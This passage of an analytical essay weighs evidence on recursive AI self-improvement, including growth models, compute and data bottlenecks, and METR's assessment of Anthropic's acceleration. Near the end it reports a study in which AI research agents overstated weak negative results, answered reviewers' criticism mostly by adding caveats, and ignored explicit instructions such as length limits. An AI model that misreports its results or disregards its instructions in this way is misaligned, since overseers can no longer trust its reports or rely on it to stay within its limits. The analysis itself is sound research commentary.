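| Cannell: a universal learner | Hardware, network size and training | One large training run, often weeks or months | Set by hardware and training, though human-level AI may arrive suddenly | General ability jumps without a matching increase in hardware or training. |
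| Pope: accumulated knowledge | Training data and the research process | Days for small trials, months for a full model | Possibly fast, but less abrupt than the rise of human culture | A model suddenly becomes much more general without any extension of its training data. |

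## Whether better learners would still wait for data, experiments and computing power

Once AI systems do AI research, each improvement in their software can help them find the next. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. It could also stall if research needs things that better software cannot supply, such as more computers or records of how people do their jobs.

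### The basic growth model

Let Q be the quality of AI software and E the total research effort that has gone into it so far. Suppose that

Q = E^r,

where r is the *feedback strength*, the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of total effort. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that software twice as good does twice as much research in a day.

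To double Q, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI doing the work is now twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the last. This is about 0.89 at r = 1.2 and 1.35 at r = 0.7. When r is exactly 1, each doubling needs twice as much work from an AI that works twice as fast, so the pace never changes. Above 1, the AI's productivity grows faster than the work does and progress speeds up. Below 1, the work grows faster and progress slows down.

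An r above 1 doesn't guarantee a sudden takeoff, because the speed also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If it takes a year, ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) take 6 years at r = 1.2, 10 years at r = 1 and 53 years at r = 0.7. If it takes a month, the same improvement at r = 1.2 takes about six months.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate r from past growth. They measure software quality by *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to the same level. If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips that AI companies use for research, so r is about 1.

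Other estimates of efficiency growth give very different answers. The table uses figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected and assumes that research effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | r | Time for each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 3.3 times |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 1.15 times |
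| Pretraining, from an earlier study | 3 times | 1.0 | the same |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.92 times |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 0.70 times |

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort now grows much faster than threefold a year, r is lower than the table suggests, unless efficiency is also growing faster.

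### What research needs besides better software

Software twice as good may not do twice as much research, because research also needs people, experiments and data. Cunningham and colleagues discuss several such bottlenecks.

Human labour remains a bottleneck as long as AI can do only part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that depend on one another. An advance can let AI do its present tasks with less computing power, or let it take over tasks that only people could do before. The first kind of advance has little effect once human tasks limit the pace of research. For example, if people's tasks take a fifth of a project's time, doing all the rest instantly makes the project only five times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues mention research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, as something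 AI may lack.

Experiments also need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and the rest into experiments. If a better algorithm helps only in a larger model, the final training run can also limit progress. Electricity, money and politics could all restrict the computing power available for that run. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

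A shortage of data can hold back a model even if its learning algorithm improves. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that argues most algorithmic progress helps models make better use of the data they have. If so, data need not become a bottleneck.

Progress on only one part of a system produces a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes. If AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling until somebody improves the other. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

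Such spurts would be common if the mind is made of many separate parts, as Hanson describes it. If Byrnes is right that general intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, there may be no neglected part to end the spurt, but the new algorithm would still need experiments and something to learn from.

Some of these limits ease as AI companies grow, because better AI earns them more money to spend on chips and data. The world's stock of AI chips already more than triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic feedback loop to be slower than one that runs through software alone.

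### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. It requires that

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

Each response is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The basic growth model leaves out the last two terms because it assumes their product is 1.

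They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining scores on many tests. On past data, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, a 4.5-point gain has to double the amount of research that gets done, or add roughly 15 per cent for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

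Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since said, in a survey about another model, that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency increases research effort by only about half, and the self-improvement loop dies out.

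The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 2 to 4 per cent a point, so the loop would be about four to seven times too weak to sustain itself. The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which says the loop would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger.

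An error in r could reverse this conclusion. With the highest estimate in the table, an r of 2.1, a gain of 9 per cent a point would already be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also think each point now adds more to research than it used to, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calculation is therefore useful for deciding what to measure, but it is weak evidence about how close the threshold is.

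### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Automated researchers could be plentiful while computers for their experiments remain scarce. The researchers might make up for the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far that is possible.

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, describes how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a company's labour and computing power start out equal and count equally towards research. If the company then gets a hundred times as much labour but no more computing power, it does about 30 times as much research if σ is 2, but less than twice as much if σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the company's research, because computing power would limit how much it could do.

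Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on computing and staff between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. The companies responded by using so much more of it per employee that wages fell as a share of this spending, which suggests that computing can replace labour.

But AI models also grew quickly, and researchers may need to test their ideas at close to full size. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

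A software-only explosion is possible if σ and r are both above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each improvement to make later ones so much easier to find that even a fixed team of people could cause an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

The data are too poor to choose between the two results. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in the same year that implies it used nine times as much for experiments as for final training. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the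 price of computing differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line, though they call the results qualitatively similar.

Researchers can get around the computing bottleneck with small experiments. If a trial at a thousandth of full size predicts the full result, the same computers can run a thousand trials instead of one. How much researchers can learn from small trials depends on the kind of prior they are looking for. Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to run on a single graphics card, so researchers could test it almost anywhere. If Cannell is right that ability comes from size and training, they would learn much less from small trials.

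### Skills that nobody has recorded

Some people expect automated researchers to overcome the shortage of data by themselves. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes their scenario. AI first automates AI research, then generates artificial data and practice environments and uses them to develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person. The AI then needs only a little real-world data to master other subjects. The whole process takes less than a year.

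In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this will not work, because AI systems become good at what they practise and nobody has the data they would need to practise most jobs. He points to how companies now add skills. Mechanize, which builds practice environments for AI, says one engineer typically spends a week on an environment that corrects a single weakness.

Programming is unusual because the text online includes the work itself, while for most other jobs the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Claude, for instance, writes well about the card game Dominion but is not very good at playing it. He thinks greater sample efficiency would not solve this, because even a learner that needs a thousandth as much data cannot learn without any.

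Reed also doubts that simulations could fill the gap. AI researchers shut away in a data centre could not tell whether their next model would be better at, say, winning an election. They would have to rely on tests, and by *Goodhart's law* a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether an AI can fix faults in real software, but Reed cites evidence that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept.

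Other information does not exist yet, so no simulator could contain it. Buyers reveal what they want when they choose between real products, and often they did not know it themselves beforehand. Reed takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He concludes that AI will acquire most skills only as businesses put it to work, and that this will be slow and expensive.

Reed is right that intelligence cannot replace facts that nobody has recorded. How long an AI would have to wait for those facts depends on how much practice it needs. People learn to negotiate or manage a business without millions of attempts because they already understand a lot about other people. An AI with equally useful priors might need only a few weeks of real work in each job, especially if many copies worked at once and pooled what they learned. Reed's argument is much weaker against a learner as efficient as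 a person than against models trained the way they are today.

He replies that nobody could develop such a learner in isolation, since comparing two learning algorithms requires a varied set of real problems. DiscoRL's learning rule is some evidence against this, because it also worked on games that were not part of the search. But all of these games had a score, which most jobs do not have.

### Measures of progress that carry over

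Patel, who had stressed how much data AI systems need, changed his mind about timing in autumn 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, partly because of AI's recent success in mathematics. AI systems have solved many open problems through persistence and by combining ideas from different fields. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that they solved the problems without those abilities.

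Patel thinks the same skills will be even more useful in AI research. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, and they can find out by trying it. A long list of solved problems is of limited value to mathematicians, who want to understand why something is true. Patel gives the example of the transformer. Several researchers had already seen the promise of attention, the method at its core, and an AI researcher he knows argues that they could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

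A reader objected that somebody first has to define a measure worth improving, and that this is most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, names several measures that would suit any kind of AI:

- How well does a model predict text it has not seen?
- How quickly does it master an unfamiliar video game?
- How many open mathematical problems can it solve?
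- Could a model that has read only texts written before 1700 work out general relativity?

Patel also argues that better learning algorithms carry over between subjects. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works for general text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and these models are now useful in many other subjects. So automated researchers could work on a narrow set of problems and still produce a more general learner.

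The history of the transformer supports him on this, but his measures are less convincing. GPT-6 Astra already learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, yet Patel says GPT-6 cannot do the work of his video editor. A model can therefore do very well on one of these measures while lacking the general ability it is meant to measure, much as Reed would predict. The test with texts from before 1700 would be harder to pass without that ability, but it offers little guidance until a model comes close to passing it.

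Cunningham and colleagues express much the same disagreement in their model. They separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while performance in most jobs improves slowly. They consider this more likely in the near term than everything accelerating. But they add that a narrow system might discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that learns while people use it. That discovery would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

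### Whether data or algorithms improved past models

Past progress gives some idea of what automated researchers would have to improve. Millidge (2025), in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that people often credit algorithms with gains that came from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that most software progress may have come from better data.

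Patel tested the idea with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they collected a published training recipe (the architecture, training settings and similar choices) and a public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

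Using the 2025 text instead of the 2019 text cut the computing power a model needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of only 3.7. The two gains were largely independent. The 2019 text consisted of web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted for. The 2025 text came from a far larger part of the web, and its makers used a program trained to recognise pages that improve a model.

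This is partly encouraging for a system that has to improve its own priors. Choosing better text can improve a model's learned prior a good deal, and the system would not need expertise in the text's subject. It could also test ideas quickly, since the largest runs in the study used 10^19 operations, or about three hours on one H100 chip at full speed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point to Patel's team, that automated researchers could try different data and see what works.

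But most of the collections were selected from the same record of the web, and the gains from selecting from a fixed stock are limited. The study did not cover text written by experts or by other models. Selecting text also cannot supply the skills Reed has in mind, because nobody has written them down.

The result may not hold for large models either. GPT-4's training took about two million times as much computation as the largest run in the study. Poor text takes up a small model's limited capacity, but a large model may learn more from a bigger collection of text, even if the average quality is lower. Patel's team also points out that many improvements to recipes were valuable because they made much larger training runs possible, and an experiment on small models cannot measure that benefit.

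In the study, Patel's team could not use his first measure, the prediction of unseen text, to compare models trained on different collections, because a model has an advantage if its training text resembles the test. They used question-answering tests instead, which gave noisier results. One of these tests put a collection rich in scientific papers and legal opinions at a disadvantage, because the questions were in ordinary English. Researchers who improve data therefore have to decide what a model should be good at before they can measure progress.

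*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict Patel's team, because it traces most gains to changes in algorithms. A summary of the paper, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, attributes 91 per cent of the efficiency gain at a training size of 2 × 10^23 operations to two changes. One was the move from LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time, to transformers. The other was the Chinchilla paper's better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more data. Together, all the other innovations Gundlach's team tested improved training efficiency by a factor of less than ten.

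The two studies are compatible. Patel's team began their comparison with GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, so it leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Both studies find fairly modest gains from better algorithms after that switch. Neither separates the contributions to the reinforcement learning that has driven much of the progress since 2024.

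The findings of Gundlach and colleagues are less encouraging for self-improvement, because the two large changes become more valuable as training runs grow. At the rates in the table of estimates, six years of progress would make small models about 11 times as efficient and the largest models over 240 times as efficient. An automated researcher that tested an advance comparable to the transformer only on small models might therefore see less than a twentieth of its benefit and discard it.

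A system with a fixed amount of computing power might also be unable to use what it discovers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the computing power for training, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Better algorithms would simply wait for more computers.

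They suggest that the future could be different. AI companies' computing power has grown rapidly, so they have looked for algorithms that make good use of it. If that growth stopped, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do. We cannot tell from the history of AI how well this would work, because the leading companies have never had to rely on it.

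Patel's *The sample efficiency black hole*, which estimates the data gap between people and machines, also argues that data matters more than training tricks. He infers this from the fact that freely available models are only about four months behind the best private ones. Competitors can copy data by questioning a private model and training on its answers, but they cannot copy its training tricks that way. The inference is uncertain, because tricks can also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs. If he is right, an AI that improved its own training data could not easily keep the advantage to itself.

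### Experience that takes real time

A learner can gain experience quickly when a computer can generate it. AlphaZero mastered chess in about four hours because it could play against itself as fast as its computers allowed. A robot learning to handle real objects has to wait for its arm to move and for things to fall. If a skill takes a million hours of practice, one robot working day and night needs 114 years. A thousand robots could do it in six weeks, but somebody has to build and repair them and put the objects back after each attempt.

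Robots can practise faster in simulation, if the simulation is accurate enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his former student call reliance on synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations as it learns from experience. This is a good reason to expect simulated practice to fall short, but such practice could still be useful preparation. A robot could learn roughly how to grip in a simulation and then use real attempts to learn how wet glass or soft cloth behaves.

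A better learner would save the most time where experience is slowest to gather. If an AI could learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, as people can, one robot could give it enough practice in a day, and copies of the AI would have the skill at once. Finding such a learner is harder, because researchers may have to test each candidate on real machines. A thousand candidates that each need 20 hours of practice would occupy a hundred robots for just over eight days. More robots would shorten this search, but not a test of whether a repair lasts a year.

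## What measurements of AI-assisted AI research show so far

Estimates of the self-improvement loop's strength have relied mostly on public test scores and engineers' reports of their own productivity. In the second half of 2026, outsiders obtained more direct evidence. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, and a team led by Princeton University researchers gave AI agents entire research questions to answer on their own.

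AI assistance can raise a model's test scores by helping engineers finish the same work sooner, improving the training data, or helping researchers find a better learning algorithm. None of these necessarily makes the finished model better at learning an unfamiliar skill from a few examples, so faster progress is hard to interpret without knowing what improved.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

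METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of any speed-up came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

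METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is a set of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi quotes METR's estimate that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

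The result depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress at the time, which would make 1.9 too high, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

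METR gives other reasons for caution. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like an acceleration (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Anthropic's models are also approaching full marks on many of the tests, so the scores are a weaker measure of ability than they used to be. However, according to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for one.

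METR's best guess is that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration under way in October 2026, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without the extra help from AI, so that help would have made its research about 1.6 times as productive.

Most of AI's help with AI research goes to human researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work but does not yet make major contributions to model training on its own, although some saw early signs that it soon might. This is fairly good evidence of faster engineering but much weaker evidence about data or learning algorithms, because an engineer can use the same assistant to build a data filter, test a new architecture or repair a broken training run.

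METR saw information that could help to separate these. According to Thezvi, it could examine Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency and data efficiency, but Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress. Even those records might not show whether the models had become better at learning new skills, because a model that needed less training data could still learn poorly from a few examples after training.

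METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the loop, and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it has little confidence in its current view.

### Redactions and computing power

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

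His reason is plausible, but Anthropic also had a financial interest in the outcome. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio describes the report as "commissioned by Anthropic", which is misleading, since METR accepts no payment for such work. However, METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

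Other critics attribute Anthropic's progress to computing power. According to Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI, they argue that the company's spending on computing is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's findings address part of this argument. Steady growth in training compute can produce steady progress, but it can explain an acceleration only if that growth speeds up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

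But Anthropic needs computing power both to train models and to run the AI systems that write code, design experiments and generate artificial data. Hyperdimensional points out that every leading company has enormously increased its computing power for such work since the period METR used as its baseline.

This doesn't contradict METR's estimate of AI's share, because AI assistance always takes computing power. But the 80 per cent figure combines the effect of better AI with the effect of using more of it, which affects what it implies about self-improvement. If Anthropic doubled its pace largely by paying to run many more copies of its models, the acceleration would end when that spending stopped growing, so it would not be self-sustaining.

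Hyperdimensional also distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, the technology plans and builds its successor by itself. According to the newsletter, AI companies show ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion, since people probably still choose most of the well-specified tasks. That fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. Weak recursion can still speed up progress a great deal, as the newsletter says.

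Salvaggio's main objection is that the tests have answers that can be checked automatically, and companies now use reinforcement learning to train models on exactly this kind of problem. Scores could therefore rise faster without any matching gain in the other abilities that self-improvement requires. METR has much the same reservation about its own result. The objection also applies to tests of learning from few examples, because a model can score higher after more practice on similar problems. Unfamiliar games such as those in ARC-AGI-3 test that ability better, but a high score on them doesn't show whether AI assistance was responsible.

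### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published several measures of how much AI contributes to its research. The table lists them alongside METR's estimate. Every figure except METR's is self-reported, and METR's relies on data that Anthropic supplied.

| Date or document (2026) | Figure | What it measures | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 80% | Share of the code added to Anthropic's software that Claude wrote | Anthropic |
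| August risk report | Less than 2 times | Speed of research compared with working without AI | Anthropic |
| August | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Share of AI research work that Claude "leads", under human supervision | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times | Speed-up | Anthropic |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Growth in test scores compared with the earlier rate | Anthropic |
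| October | 12 times | Employees' estimates of their own productivity gain | Informal polls of Anthropic staff |
| November | 1.9 times | Growth in test scores compared with the earlier rate | METR |

The share of code that Claude writes measures only engineering, and measures it poorly, because that code may replace work that would have taken an engineer little time. The share of research that Claude leads is closer to what self-improvement requires, but it doesn't measure the value of the work, and routine projects are probably the easiest to hand over. Thezvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that research could be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Six months of data are too few to support such a forecast well, and the last projects to be handed over may be the hardest.

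The highest figure came from Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model. They thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains differ from the gain to the company as a whole. In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size and question framing.

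A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. The unchanged part might include waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next.

Anthropic's assessment changed quickly over the autumn. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR, which also saw a private version of the August risk report, said the public version understated the acceleration at the time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's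 early-warning threshold.

A few days before METR published its findings, Anthropic amended the filing for its share sale. According to Hyperdimensional, the company warned in the filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI. That definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of its models. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

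The August statement compared research with and without AI, while METR compared the growth of test scores in two periods. The move from "not yet twice as fast" to "imminently" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that research sped up sharply in three months. The Haiku 5.5 card's figure of 1.7 also rose to 1.9 when METR added results from newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

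Before METR's report came out, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop was about 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. The growth model suggests that a doubling of Anthropic's pace is compatible with his estimate.

For a feedback strength of 1, each point on the Epoch index must raise research productivity by roughly 15 per cent. METR's central figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's research about 1.6 times as productive. That is about 3 per cent for each of the 16 points between the Claude model of February 2025 and Opus 4.8, so the loop is about five times too weak. METR's wider range puts research at 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI still causes 80 per cent of the increase, the loop is between 3 and 12 times too weak, a range that contains Naam's.

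The calculation assumes that the gain built up evenly over the 16 points. Anthropic's unreleased models probably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would spread the gain over more points and make the loop weaker still. But the latest improvements may have helped researchers much more than earlier ones. If the whole gain had come from the last three points, the loop would already be strong enough. The published evidence isn't enough to rule out either possibility or to determine the feedback strength.

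Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace while the loop remains too weak to run on its own, because the company still receives money, chips and people from outside. The calculation also does not show whether a gain came from a new learning algorithm or from better data, since both appear in the index only as higher scores.

### Two research questions for AI agents

An AI system that does research by itself has to decide what is worth investigating and notice when an approach has failed. Most tests leave this out. They give an agent a number to improve, and agents have beaten human experts on some of these tests, such as speeding up the training of small language models. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no such number in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

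An AI agent received the central question of each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper concerned personas, and the other TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent did not receive the papers themselves, and it could not look up their findings because they were not public. Each paper's original authors later graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

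Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models, further credit for GPUs, and web access. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the original authors firmly rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
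| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents understood the questions, and their first ideas were good and much like the directions the authors had taken. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, and presented the negative results as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again.

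The agents also made poor use of the help they had. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts over dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance. These reviews identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with hours left and less than half of their credit spent, and both ignored explicit instructions, including limits on the paper's length.

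Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind review avoids that bias but is unreliable in other ways. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

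These results suggest that the models' engineering ability is well ahead of their research judgement. Poor learning during the project may explain some of the failures, since the agents received useful criticism but did not change their plans. Training might also have taught them to finish tasks quickly, or given them too little practice with projects that last several days. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

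They also help clarify the scope of METR's finding. Game scores guided DiscoRL's search, but nobody could automatically score whether these agents' explanations were sound. If general intelligence depends on a short algorithm that nobody has thought of, the judgement these agents lacked may matter more than fast engineering. If it comes mostly from better data and larger training runs, fast engineering could achieve a lot without that judgement.

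The agents used an older model than those behind METR's latest figures. Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October and had not released any of them when METR reported. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Opus 5. An agent that abandoned a failing approach and designed a better experiment would be much stronger evidence of automated research than another rise in the share of code that AI writes.

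### What researchers expect to limit automation

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR describes, so the answers are expectations rather than reactions to it.

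Seventeen of the researchers expected AI to master programming first and then gradually take over research. One, at a leading AI company, thought a model very good at coding would already be almost very good at AI research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested are evidence against this view, because they did adequate engineering but inadequate research.

In the first stage the researchers described, AI makes everyone faster, but its work still has to wait for people to check it. A professor predicted that once AI can carry out whole projects, people will be the bottleneck and companies will do everything they can to remove them. Removing people would speed up research only if the AI systems had acquired the judgement those people supplied.

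Computing power came up in ten interviews. A company cannot use the same chips for its own research and for its customers at the same time. One former employee of a leading company thought that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which would be a strong reason to keep the chips for research. But the need to earn revenue and satisfy investors, which also came up in ten interviews, pushes companies to sell access to their models.

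University researchers doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the leading companies did. The interviews can't show which group is right. They are also not a representative poll, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the team recruited some for their published work on self-improvement.

Half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. This would make progress harder to measure from outside, as Anthropic's scores already illustrate. According to thezvi, it can be argued that they show a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate of progress, but only if Anthropic's unreleased models are left out.
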